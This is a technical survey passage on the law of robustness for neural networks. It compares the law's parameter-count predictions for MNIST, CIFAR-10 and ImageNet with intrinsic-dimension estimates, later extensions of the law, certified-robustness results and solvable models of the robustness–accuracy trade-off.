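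With fewer parameters, the fit becomes less smooth at the rate the theorem predicts. Projecting the points onto a subspace with p/n dimensions means each bump takes about p/n numbers to describe. The projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of √(p/(nd)), so the bumps have to be narrower and the Lipschitz constant rises to order √(nd/p). With d = 784 and a 49-dimensional subspace, the distances shrink to a quarter and the bumps become four times as steep.

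The table gives the value of √(nd/p) for d = 784, with constants and the noise factor set to 1.

| Parameters per example | Total for 60,000 examples | Lower bound on the Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 | 28 |
| 10 | 600,000 | 8.9 |
| 49 | 2.9 million | 4 |
| 196 | 11.8 million | 2 |
| 784 | 47 million | 1 |

Halving the steepness requires four times as many parameters. The smallest change that could bring a score of +1 to zero grows from 0.036 in the top row to 1 in the bottom row, which is the length of the image vector.

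However, the Lipschitz constant describes only the steepest place in the input space. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small, so a large constant does not mean that the model is fragile at most images. Nor does a smooth fit guarantee useful predictions, since the bump function is stable but returns 0 at nearly every new random input. The law therefore puts no direct limit on clean or robust accuracy on test images. The law also depends on how smoothness is measured. Under another measure, the Barron norm, a two-layer network can be as small and as smooth as possible at the same time.

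### How many parameters for MNIST?

Bubeck and Sellke nevertheless compared the law with the MNIST experiment by Mądry and colleagues, and they call the comparison highly speculative. They read from the capacity curve that robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 × 10⁶.

To predict such numbers from nd, Bubeck and Sellke had to choose d. Images of digits do not vary freely in every pixel, so they used an "effective dimension", roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. They assumed a value between 15 and 150. Multiplying by 60,000 images gives 0.9 to 9 million parameters, which they round to 10⁶ to 10⁷. Using all 784 pixels as d would give 47 million, more than 15 times the size of the largest network in the experiment.

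They judged this far more accurate than the classical rule of one parameter per example, which predicts a number of order 10⁴. That holds for the largest network, whose 3 million parameters lie inside the predicted range and are 50 times the number of images. It holds less well for the jump in accuracy, which came at about 3.3 parameters per image, when the law's lowest prediction is 4.5 times that. Because the law gives a minimum, a network that succeeds with fewer parameters than predicted is harder to explain than one that uses more. The jump may also partly reflect the difficulty of training narrow networks at a large attack budget, which Liu and colleagues documented.

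Published estimates of MNIST's dimension disagree by more than a factor of ten. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. In data of dimension D, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows like r^D, so they could estimate D from the spacing of the nearest few neighbours. Their estimates for MNIST ranged from 7 to 13, depending on how many neighbours they used.

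*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) estimates the dimension with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images. For a slightly noisy image, the model's correction points straight back to the surface on which the clean images lie. Collecting many corrections around one image shows which directions lead off the surface, and the number of remaining directions is the surface's dimension. The estimates ran from 66 for the digit 1 to 152 for the digit 9. On artificial images with a known dimension of 100, the neighbour method gave between 34 and 40, while the diffusion method gave 98 and 100. This is good evidence that the neighbour method underestimates the dimension when the true value is high.

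Other estimates for MNIST also vary widely. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports 97, with a standard deviation of 18.4, but only 29.8 after shrinking the images to 12 × 12 pixels. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to the digit 1 alone and got values from 8 to 85. Bubeck and Sellke's range of 15 to 150 is therefore a fair summary of what researchers know about MNIST, but such a wide range makes agreement with the experiment easy.

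### The ImageNet prediction

ImageNet has 1.4 × 10⁷ images with about 2 × 10⁵ values each. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that its effective dimension is a couple of orders of magnitude below the number of values per image, and concluded that good robust models would need at least 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. Robustly trained ImageNet networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. Bubeck and Sellke suggested that robust models for ImageNet might not exist yet simply because networks were a couple of orders of magnitude too small. Robustly trained vision models have since reached a billion parameters, a tenth of the lower estimate of what is needed.

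This prediction has much weaker support than the one for MNIST. Dividing the predicted number of parameters by the number of images gives an effective dimension between about 700 and 7,000, whereas Pope and colleagues estimated 26 to 43. Huang, Chen and Chung (2026), in *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle*, got values between 21 and 59 for two classes, koalas and butterflies, with four versions of their method. Even if the estimate by Pope and colleagues is ten times too low, as the diffusion results suggest for MNIST, the law would require only 4 to 6 billion parameters.

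The figure of 14 million images is also open to question. It is the size of the full ImageNet collection, but robust models usually train on the 1,000-class subset, which has about 1.28 million images.

| Dataset | Assumed dimension | Basis | Images × dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 60,000 images | 7–13 | Pope and colleagues | 0.4–0.8 million |
| | 15–150 | Bubeck and Sellke | 0.9–9 million |
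| | 66–152 | Stanczuk and colleagues | 4–9 million |
| | 784 | every pixel | 47 million |
| ImageNet, 14 million images | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues | 0.36–0.6 billion |
| | 700–7,000 | implied by Bubeck and Sellke | 10–100 billion |
| | 150,528 | every pixel value | 2,100 billion |
| ImageNet, 1.28 million images | 26–43 | Pope and colleagues | 33–55 million |
| | 700–7,000 | implied by Bubeck and Sellke | 0.9–9 billion |

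The networks of 2021 were either far too small or already large enough, depending on the row. The same uncertainty applies to CIFAR-10. Pope and colleagues put its dimension at 13 to 26, which would require about a million parameters, but using its 3,072 pixel values as the dimension would require 154 million. WRN-28-10 has 36.5 million parameters, which is more than enough by the first estimate but too few by the second.

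An estimate of intrinsic dimension may not be the right number to use for d. In the theorem, d measures how tightly smooth functions concentrate, while the estimators measure how images vary locally. The two agree for a uniform distribution on a sphere. On a long, thin surface of the same dimension, a smooth function can change a great deal from one end to the other, so the law would be weaker. Bubeck and Sellke describe substituting intrinsic dimension for d as a hope, based partly on the variety of distributions known to satisfy isoperimetry.

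Bubeck and Sellke list other gaps between the theorem and the experiment. The theorem uses ℓ2 distance, while Mądry and colleagues used ℓ∞. On MNIST, a budget of 0.3 per pixel lets an attacker make a change of ℓ2 length up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, so the two kinds of robustness differ greatly. Bubeck and Sellke believe a version of the law holds for ℓ∞, since their argument works for any norm in which the data satisfy isoperimetry. The theorem also concerns training error and worst-case steepness, while Mądry and colleagues measured accuracy on attacked test images. To connect these measures, Bubeck and Sellke assumed that good robust test accuracy implies both a close fit to the training data and a small Lipschitz constant.

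The noise is the hardest part of the theorem to match to MNIST, because few MNIST labels are actually wrong. Bubeck and Sellke interpret σ² as the difficult part of the task, roughly the error rate of a good ordinary classifier, which is a couple of percent. But their estimate of nd parameters leaves out the factor ε/σ. If σ² is 0.02 and the fit is exact, the bound reaches 1 at 0.02nd parameters instead of nd, and the MNIST prediction drops to between 18,000 and 180,000. The theorem's unknown constants could also raise or lower it. The estimates are therefore best used to illustrate how the required number of parameters scales with the amount and dimension of the data.

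### Distillation and early stopping

Distillation might make the extra parameters unnecessary after training. It first trains a large "teacher" network, then trains a small "student" network to reproduce the teacher's outputs. The student could in principle be as smooth as the teacher with far fewer parameters.

The theorem rules this out for any student that still fits the noisy labels. It applies to all the functions that p parameters can describe, including a distilled network, however good its teacher was. Distillation can only help training find a better small network among them. Pruning has the same limit. Choosing which s of a network's P weights to keep adds only about s log(P/s) to log N, so the number of remaining weights still determines the bound, up to a logarithmic factor.

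A small network can still be smooth if it does not fit the noise. The theorem's condition fails when training error stays at σ² or above, so the network's Lipschitz constant can be small. Bubeck and Sellke mention that early stopping, which ends training once the error reaches the noise level, can achieve this, and they note that experiments have already supported the idea. Their theorem also gives a generalization bound, since it implies that smooth functions with far fewer than nd parameters cannot memorize noise.

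This possibility weakens the law as an explanation for the loss of clean accuracy. A smooth small network whose error on new data equals σ² is as accurate as any model can be, so memorizing the noise would not improve it. Under the law, a network with too few parameters cannot be smooth and also memorize noisy labels. This limit implies a loss of clean accuracy only if the network also can't learn the true pattern smoothly, which depends on how complicated that pattern is and not on the noise.

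## How far the law of robustness reaches

Bubeck and Sellke proved the law for models with weights of limited size, inputs that satisfy isoperimetry, and a squared-error fit to noisy training labels. Image classifiers only partly meet these conditions. Later results relax the conditions one by one, but some of the relaxed versions are considerably weaker than the original.

### Weights of any size

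The 2020 conjecture put no limit on the weights of a two-layer network. In July 2026 Yitzchak Shmalo proved it up to a logarithm, in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, for ReLU and every other continuous activation made of straight pieces. The inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere in at least three dimensions. With high probability, every network of m ReLU neurons that fits n labels to a margin ε below the noise level satisfies

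$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;c\,\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{(m+1)\,\log\big(C(m+1)nd/\varepsilon\big)}}$$

Bubeck and Sellke counted functions by rounding each weight to a grid, which takes infinitely many grid points if a weight has no upper limit. Shmalo counts the functions that smooth networks can produce, whatever weights produce them. A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and sloped on the other, so it puts a crease in the network's output. Merging the neurons that share a hyperplane leaves one crease per hyperplane, with a coefficient α that measures how sharply the slope changes there. Almost every point on a crease lies on no other crease. Near such a point the rest of the network is a plane, which cannot cancel the change. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L stays between −L and L, so it can change by at most 2L, and |α| is therefore at most 2L. (On the sphere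 the limit has an extra geometric factor.)

Two neurons with coefficients of +1,000,000 and −1,000,000 cancel if they share a hyperplane, so merging removes both. If their hyperplanes are parallel but even slightly apart, the output between them has a slope of a million and the network is not smooth. Every smooth network therefore has an equivalent form with bounded coefficients, and the counting argument works on that form.

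The argument works only for activations with kinks, such as ReLU. With a smooth activation, two nearly identical neurons with huge opposite coefficients can add up to a function with a small Lipschitz constant, and the conjecture is still open for such activations except at very small widths. For wide ReLU networks, the bound is tight up to its logarithmic factor, because an explicit network with 2n neurons fits well-separated data with a Lipschitz constant below 5. Nobody has shown that two-layer networks with far fewer neurons can achieve a Lipschitz constant as low as √(n/m).

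Adding a third layer can break the law if the weights are unbounded. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks of this kind that fit generic data far more smoothly than √(nd/p) would allow. The crease argument fails for them because an outer neuron can cancel a crease made by an inner one. For example, ReLU(−1,000,000·ReLU(t)) is zero for every t, even though the outer neuron's input has a very sharp crease. Trained networks have weights of ordinary size, so this exception matters little in practice.

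### Data without isoperimetry

Isoperimetry is harder to defend for photographs. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang assumed only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, measured in any norm. Smooth functions on such data need not concentrate more tightly as the dimension grows, so d drops out of the bound:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\tilde\Omega\!\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n}{p}}\right)$$

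Wu, Huang and Zhang suggest that about n parameters, instead of nd, may therefore be enough for a smooth fit, and they mention that a model with a million parameters can robustly fit CIFAR-10. But a weaker lower bound is not evidence that small models succeed, and their lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, about ε√(n/p), adds very little. As Peter (2026) notes in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, they also showed that any fit below the noise level, smooth or not, takes about nε² parameters. At that size ε√(n/p) equals 1, and it is smaller for larger models. Any function that takes the values −1 and +1 inside a ball of diameter 2 already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.

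Their other bound holds for every function, however many parameters it has:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\ge\;\Omega\big(\varepsilon\,n^{1/d}\big)$$

A d-dimensional unit ball has room for only about (1/r)^d points at distance r from one another, so among n points many pairs lie within about n^(−1/d). Noise gives some of these pairs different labels, and a function that fits both labels must have a slope of at least about n^(1/d) between them. For MNIST's 60,000 images and 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is 1.01, and reaching 2 would take 2^784 images. If the images lie on a 10-dimensional surface, the value is about 3, so this lower bound could matter for real images only if their intrinsic dimension is low.

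Wu, Huang and Zhang suggest that it might be better to shrink very large datasets or pad them with extra input dimensions. That advice follows only for models that fit the noise. In experiments on CIFAR-10, extra images have raised robust accuracy, often by a lot.

Peter relaxed four assumptions and kept the rate √(nd/p) in each case:

- Inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, including log-concave distributions (those whose density has a logarithm that never curves upwards). For these the constant worsens slightly with dimension.
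- Mixtures of clusters that differ in how tightly smooth functions concentrate on them. An average over the clusters replaces the worst cluster's constant, which suits photographs of different classes better.
- Models with K outputs. The bound loses a factor of √K, or about 32 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, unless the noise is independent of the input.
- Examples that form a Markov chain, where each input depends on the one before.

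The first of these holds only while a complexity term, which is at least 3.9 times the number of parameters, stays below 61n, so it covers only models with at most about 16 parameters per example. It shows that small models must be rough on such data, but it cannot show that a smooth fit takes nd parameters. Peter also proved that some restriction of this kind is unavoidable.

Peter's constants are explicit, so the law's lower bound on the Lipschitz constant can be calculated. The basic bound has a factor of 1/512. For coin-toss labels and one parameter per example, and leaving out the logarithm, it is √d/512, where d is the number of values in each input. This is 0.05 for MNIST and 0.76 for ImageNet images of 150,528 values. Peter did not try to optimize the constants, and the true ones are probably much better. Still, this version of the theorem does not rule out a Lipschitz constant of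 1 for any network with at least one parameter per image on either dataset.

### The average distance to the boundary

A classifier outputs a label, which jumps at the decision boundary, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Its underlying score has one, but multiplying the score by ten multiplies the constant by ten and changes no label. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues replaced the Lipschitz constant by class stability S(f), the expected ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. They considered a finite family of two-class classifiers and let p be the logarithm of its size, which corresponds roughly to the number of parameters. If p ≥ n and the data satisfy isoperimetry with constant c, then with high probability every classifier whose training error is at least ε below the best true error in the family satisfies

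$$S(f)\;<\;\max\left\{\frac{3K}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{c\,p}{nd}},\;\sqrt{\frac{8c}{d}\log\frac{6K}{\varepsilon}}\right\}$$

where K is a fixed constant. With p close to n, the average distance is at most of order 1/√d. Keeping it constant as the dimension grows takes about nd parameters, the same number as in the original law. (This version needs mild regularity conditions. Without them the first term weakens to p/(n√d), which reaches a constant at n√d parameters.)

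The change from a worst case to an average matters because a large Lipschitz constant may describe one steep spot that no image comes near, whereas class stability, S(f), is the average distance from the data to the decision boundary. Class stability also limits robust accuracy on new images. If a classifier resists every change of length ρ on a share A of new inputs, its average distance to the boundary is at least Aρ, so A can be no larger than S(f)/ρ. With an average distance of 0.05, at most half of new images can withstand changes of length 0.1. Too few parameters therefore imply low robust accuracy on new data for classifiers that fit the noise, as long as isoperimetry holds.

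Von Berg and colleagues tested the trend with normally trained networks. On CIFAR-10, they used fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048, and convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024. They trained each network until it classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, except the 128-wide network with eight hidden layers, which had not reached that level after 400 epochs. They ran several ℓ2 attacks on test images with seven budgets between 0.01 and 2.0, recorded the smallest change that altered the label, and repeated everything with five random seeds.

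Stability rose with width in all these CIFAR-10 networks and then tended to level off. The widest eight-layer network has about 36 million weights, less than a quarter of nd = 154 million, so the law should restrict stability in all of them. The fully connected networks reached a test accuracy of only about 50%, far below any serious CIFAR-10 classifier. On MNIST, stability in the eight-layer networks fell at first because of unequal training times. When von Berg and colleagues extended the range of widths to 16,384, or about 1.9 billion weights, stability rose with width again among the widest networks.

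The measured distances have errors in both directions. When no attack succeeded, von Berg and colleagues recorded a distance of 2.0, which is too low. This happened mostly in the largest networks. But when an attack misses a nearby adversarial example, the measured distance is too high, and Lee and Chandrakasan found this problem was worst in wide, normally trained networks. DeepFool, one of the attacks used, works from the class scores instead of the loss, so it should be less affected.

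A test on artificial Gaussian data bears on isoperimetry. When the variance was small, stability rose with width and then levelled off, as it had on images. When the variance was large, so that smooth functions concentrate less, stability fell again in the widest networks. If photographs resemble the large-variance data, the benefit of width may not carry over to them.

### From a smooth fit to robust test accuracy

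To apply the original law to robust accuracy on new images, Bubeck and Sellke assumed that a small robust test error implies a small training error and a small Lipschitz constant. They called the relation between these quantities an open problem, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of it.

They start with a simple inequality. If f has Lipschitz constant L, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ρ can move its output by at most Lρ. The squared error on attacked training examples is therefore at most (√R + Lρ)², where R is the error on the clean training examples. On new data no model can have an expected error below the noise level σ², with or without an attack. Subtracting gives

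$$\text{robust test error}-\text{robust training error}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

Suppose 5% of labels are flipped at random, so that σ² = 0.19, and a model with L = 2 fits every training label. With ρ = 0.1, its robust training error is at most 0.04, and its robust error on new data is at least 0.15 higher. Robust training error therefore underestimates robust error on new data when a smooth model memorizes noise.

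Even without an attack (ρ = 0), the inequality gives a lower bound of 0.19 on the difference for ordinary error, because a model that has memorized random labels cannot predict new ones. Because the inequality bounds the difference only from below, it does not show that any smooth model does well on new data. For example, the sum of bumps that Bubeck and Sellke used for their smooth fit has low robust training error but is useless on new inputs.

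More and colleagues used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can match random signs, to turn this difference into a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Over all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is of order n^(1/d), like the one by Wu, Huang and Zhang. For the subset of functions with a small robust loss, it depends on the attack budget ρ and on a term √(r/n), where r is the upper limit on that loss. None of these results involves the number of parameters, so they connect smoothness with robust generalization but neither with network size.

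Bubeck and Sellke's assumption therefore remains unproved, and half of it is false as a general statement, because a model can have the lowest possible robust error on new data without its training error falling below the noise level. The other half is doubtful, because good accuracy on attacked images does not limit how steep the function is far from them.

### Stopping before the noise

That gap in the assumption also provides the easiest way around the law. Suppose again that 5% of the labels are flipped. The best prediction is +0.9 for inputs whose true label is +1 and −0.9 for the others, with an average squared error of 0.19. A network that learns this rule and stops there has ε = 0, so the law places no limit on its smoothness, and a small network can be as smooth as the rule permits. Further training can reduce the error only by matching individual flipped labels, each of which needs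 a bump in the function.

For a network with ten parameters per MNIST image, √(nd/p) is 8.9. With the constants set to 1, the law requires a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.8 at a training error of 0.10 and at least 3.9 at a training error of zero. The inequality by More and colleagues also weakens as training error rises, and at 0.19 it no longer implies any difference between training and test error.

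Bubeck and Sellke regard 2020 experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter as confirmation of the law. The experiments studied robust overfitting, in which the loss on attacked training images keeps falling as adversarial training continues, but robust accuracy on test images gets worse. Stopping training earlier avoids the decline. This fits the law, although robust overfitting could also have causes other than label noise.

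Nobody knows the noise level σ² for a real dataset, so people stop training when robust accuracy on held-out images peaks. The noise is not negligible. Wu, Huang and Zhang cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong.

### Why the width lemma does not contradict the law

Wu, Chen and colleagues proved that the loss gradient of a wide network near its random initialization is at most of order √(mH), for H layers of width m, and took this as a reason why wide networks are less stable. Greater width seems to help under the law of robustness, but the two results are compatible. Theirs is an upper bound on the gradient for networks close to initialization, while the law is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of every network that fits the noise, however it was trained.

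For a two-layer network with 60,000 training examples, the lower bound √(n/m) falls from 24 at a width of 100 to 7.7 at 1,000 and 2.4 at 10,000. The upper bound rises by a factor of 3.2 with each tenfold increase in width. The two bounds scale the network's output differently, so only their directions are comparable. Widening a network increases the range between them, and neither bound determines where in that range a trained network falls.

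Under the law of robustness, having enough parameters is necessary for a network to be robust but not sufficient, even among networks that stay near their starting weights. In work that Peter summarizes, Bombari and colleagues (2023) studied two simplified models. A random-features model, where only the output layer learns, stayed non-robust however many parameters it had. A model based on the neural tangent kernel, with an activation that treats positive and negative inputs alike, became as robust as the law permits at about nd parameters.

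### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

The most direct experiment would be to enlarge a network while holding its smoothness fixed and see whether it fits better. Research on certified robustness comes close. Dividing a two-class classifier's score by its Lipschitz constant gives a radius within which no change to the input can alter the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with such a guarantee at a stated radius. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. Von Berg and colleagues also used the average ratio of score to Lipschitz constant to extend their law to infinite families of classifiers.

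The standard guarantee for a deep network uses the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants, which is often far too large. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) identifies residual blocks as a particular problem. An ordinary block adds a nonlinear branch g(x) to its input, and the quick bound on the block's constant is 1 plus the constant of g. If g(x) were −x/2, the bound would be 1.5, even though the block halves every distance. The paper's network, LiResNet, makes the branch linear, so the whole block is one linear map whose constant is easy to compute. This gave the first deterministic guarantees on ImageNet.

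*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled from tens of millions of parameters to two billion. The network mixes channels with orthogonal matrices and mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some channels sideways. Both operations preserve all distances. The nonlinearity takes the absolute value of some channels. LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrices directly, whereas earlier methods had to convert ordinary weights into orthogonal ones at every step, which took a lot of computation. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, including those for BRONet, a 2025 design by Lai and colleagues.

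| Network | Parameters | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| LipNeXt, generated images added | 256M | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt, generated images added | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

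These radii are small. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is about 0.14, while the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows changes to a CIFAR-10 image with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74.

Without extra images, quadrupling the parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and certified accuracy at the smallest radius by 2.0 points, but lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to robust overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images, doubling the network's size improved clean accuracy and certified accuracy at every radius reported. Both the amount of data and the size of the network limited accuracy in these experiments.

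Larger networks had more room to improve results on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained 32-layer networks of five widths on 400 ImageNet classes and certified their robustness at a radius of 1. The parameter count roughly doubles from each width to the next.

| Width | Parameters | Clean | Certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64M | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 1,456 | about 130M | 43.5% | 24.5% |
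| 2,048 | 256M | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 512M | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 4,096 | 1B | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of width added between 2.3 and 3.2 points of clean accuracy and between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy, with no sign of levelling off. Depth helped less. At a width of 2,048, going from 32 to 128 layers added 1.7 points of clean accuracy and 0.6 points of certified accuracy. Even these gains are uncertain, because Hu and colleagues report the clean accuracy of a 128-layer network of this width as 47.5% in one comparison and 50.1% in another.

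The gains also depend on the network's design. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reached 42.5% clean accuracy, while an older network with 1.1 billion reached 32.1%.

On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt had 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy when trained for a radius of 36/255, and 41.0% and 22.4% when trained for a radius of 1. BRONet, which has 86 million parameters and was trained with additional generated images, had already reached 52.3% and 40.7% at the smaller radius. LipNeXt is 23 times as large, but its certified accuracy was only half a point higher.

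Hu and colleagues trained no unconstrained version of LipNeXt, so it is unknown how much the constraint lowers clean accuracy. As a rough comparison, the normally trained Inception v3 of Kurakin and colleagues reached 78.4% on ImageNet in 2016, 21 points above the largest LipNeXt at the smaller radius. Part of that difference comes from requiring the network to be smooth everywhere, including in parts of the input space that contain no images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes that, after ten years of research, nobody knows how to train highly accurate classifiers with guaranteed robustness.

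### The law and clean accuracy

For a network with p parameters that must keep its Lipschitz constant at L, the law can be turned round to give the lowest training error it can reach:

$$\text{training error}\;\ge\;\sigma^2-\tilde O\!\left(\sigma L\sqrt{\frac{p}{nd}}\right)$$

The right-hand side never rises above σ². As p shrinks, the network loses only its ability to memorize noise, and no model can achieve an error below σ² on new data. Taken by itself, the law therefore implies no loss of clean accuracy, even for a network with far fewer than nd parameters.

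The law of robustness would imply a trade-off between robustness and accuracy if fitting the "noise" helped a network classify new inputs. This is possible under Bubeck and Sellke's interpretation of the noise level σ² as the difficult part of the task. Some difficult images may be rare but correctly labelled, such as a cat seen from an odd angle, and a network too small to fit them smoothly would misclassify similar cats in the test set. Small robust networks could plausibly lose clean accuracy this way. But the proof relies on noise that cannot be predicted from the input, and a correct label is not noise in that sense. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a law without noise may exist, and expect that proving it would require analysing how networks learn as well as what they can represent.

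Even such a law would not fully explain why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. Mądry and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 networks, and the wider one fitted nearly all its adversarially perturbed training images but still lost 7.9 points of clean accuracy. A limit on what the network could fit therefore cannot explain that loss.

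## Solvable models in which extra parameters help or hurt

Theorists have also studied the trade-off between robustness and accuracy in problems simple enough to solve exactly. In some of these problems only a complex model can be both accurate and robust, while in others extra parameters make the trained model worse.

### A cue that an attacker can erase

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, built a problem where simple classifiers face a trade-off that more complex ones escape. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of n input values independently equals the label with probability 51% and its opposite with probability 49%, and an attacker may change every value by up to 1/2. The simple classifiers are linear, meaning that they take a weighted sum of the inputs and return its sign. Accuracy is easy to calculate for a plain sum:

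| Input values summed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 3 | 51.5% | 13.3% |
| 40,000 | 99.997% | 0% |

With 40,000 values, the sum averages 800 in the direction of the true label and typically differs from that by about 200, so it almost never has the wrong sign. But the attacker can move it by 20,000. Using fewer values reduces how far the attacker can move the sum, but also makes the classifier less accurate. Nakkiran proved that all sums of this type have such a trade-off.

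A classifier that first rounds every input value to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and has 99.997% robust accuracy. Two ReLU units per input are enough for the rounding, so the robust classifier isn't much larger than the linear one. The rounding is nonlinear, so adding more linear weights can't reproduce it.

In another of Nakkiran's problems, the robust classifier has to be enormous. The input is a string z of n random bits plus one extra number that reveals the label. The label is also a function g(z), but g is so irregular that computing it takes time exponential in n. A normally trained classifier can use the extra number to be right every time. An attacker can erase that number, so a robust classifier has to compute g. Under attack, any small classifier does barely better than guessing, but a large enough one is always right. The capacity explanation would be entirely correct for photographs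 if they had this structure.

Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature, and suggests replacing it with one that is too hard only for networks of a given size. The constructions show that too little capacity can cause the trade-off, whereas in the problem of Tsipras and colleagues the trade-off exists for classifiers of every size.

### Fitting training images and classifying new ones

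Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, compared the network size needed for robustness on training data with the size needed on new data. For N training points with d values each, a ReLU network with about Nd parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, can correctly label every input in a ball around each training point, provided the ball's radius is less than a quarter of the smallest distance between classes. This parameter count is of the same order as in the law of robustness. CIFAR-10 meets the condition on the radius, since a quarter of its smallest class distance is 0.053 and the usual perturbation budget is 0.031. Fewer parameters may be enough, because *The Cost of Robustness* found that about √N suffice when the radius is a small enough fraction of the class separation.

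Robustness on new data can require vastly more parameters. Li and colleagues place the inputs on a grid in d − 1 dimensions and encode the label in the last coordinate, which is slightly above 1/2 for one class and slightly below it for the other. A linear classifier that splits the data at 1/2 labels every point correctly, and an algorithm can learn a nearly perfect linear classifier from a modest number of examples. But an attacker can push the last coordinate across 1/2, so a robust classifier must determine the label from the position on the grid. Because the labels follow no pattern on the grid, a classifier has to store K^(d−1) unrelated labels, where K is the number of positions along each axis. The proof uses this to show that the minimum number of parameters is exponential in d. For CIFAR-10's dimension and class separation, the formula gives about 10^345.

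Photographs are much more regular than this grid. If the images lie on a surface of dimension k, Li and colleagues show that a size roughly exponential in k is enough, at least against attacks that stay on the surface. Their lower bound for this case is of order

$$\Big(2\epsilon\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}$$

where 2ε is the distance between classes. For CIFAR-10 this exceeds 1 only if k is above about 138, and Pope and colleagues estimated 13 to 26. Their method tends to underestimate high dimensions, but on those figures the bound says nothing about CIFAR-10.

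Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops on test images because practical networks have limited expressive power, not because training algorithms are poor. The results from the wide network of Mądry and colleagues are consistent with this, but a shortage of data would produce the same results. On the grid, a network could learn the arbitrary labels only by training on most of them, so a bigger network would not help without an exponentially larger training set.

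### Robust training examples that raise clean error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubt that capacity is the problem, because deep networks can fit even random labels. They show that robust training can raise clean error even when the model can represent a perfect classifier and every label is correct. Li and colleagues' results weaken the argument from random labels, since fitting a training set can take far fewer parameters than being robust on new data.

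Their smallest example is a linear model with three weights. The true weights are (1, 0, 1), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with label 1. Robust training adds a perturbed version of this input, (1, 1, 0), whose true label is also 1. Many weight vectors fit both examples exactly, and training picks the shortest one, as gradient descent does for linear models when it starts from zero. In new inputs, the first value has a mean square of 1 and the second a mean square of 10, so an error in the second weight adds ten times as much to the expected squared error as an equal error in the first.

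Normal training gives the weights (0, 0, 1). The first weight is off by 1, so the clean error is 1. Adding the perturbed example to training forces the first two weights to add up to 1. The shortest weight vector that satisfies this is (½, ½, 1), which raises the clean error to 0.25 + 10 × 0.25 = 2.75. The model now fits the perturbed example, but it gives a weight of ½ to the second input, which has no effect on the label.

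Small changes to the example show what causes the damage:

| Model and data | Clean error, normal training | Clean error, perturbed example added |
|---|---|---|
| All three weights | 1 | 2.75 |
| Second weight removed | 1 | 0 |
| First weight removed | 1 | 11 |
| All three weights, plus the example (0, 1, 0) with label 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All three weights, but keeping close to the normal fit | 1 | 0.09 |

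Removing a parameter can fix the problem or make it much worse, depending on which parameter is removed. Adding one more informative example also fixes it. If both input values had a mean square of 1, the perturbed example would have lowered the error from 1 to 0.5. The perturbed example therefore raises the error only when there is too little data to determine the weights and the preference for weights with a small norm does not match how the inputs vary. Raghunathan and colleagues prove this for noiseless linear regression in general.

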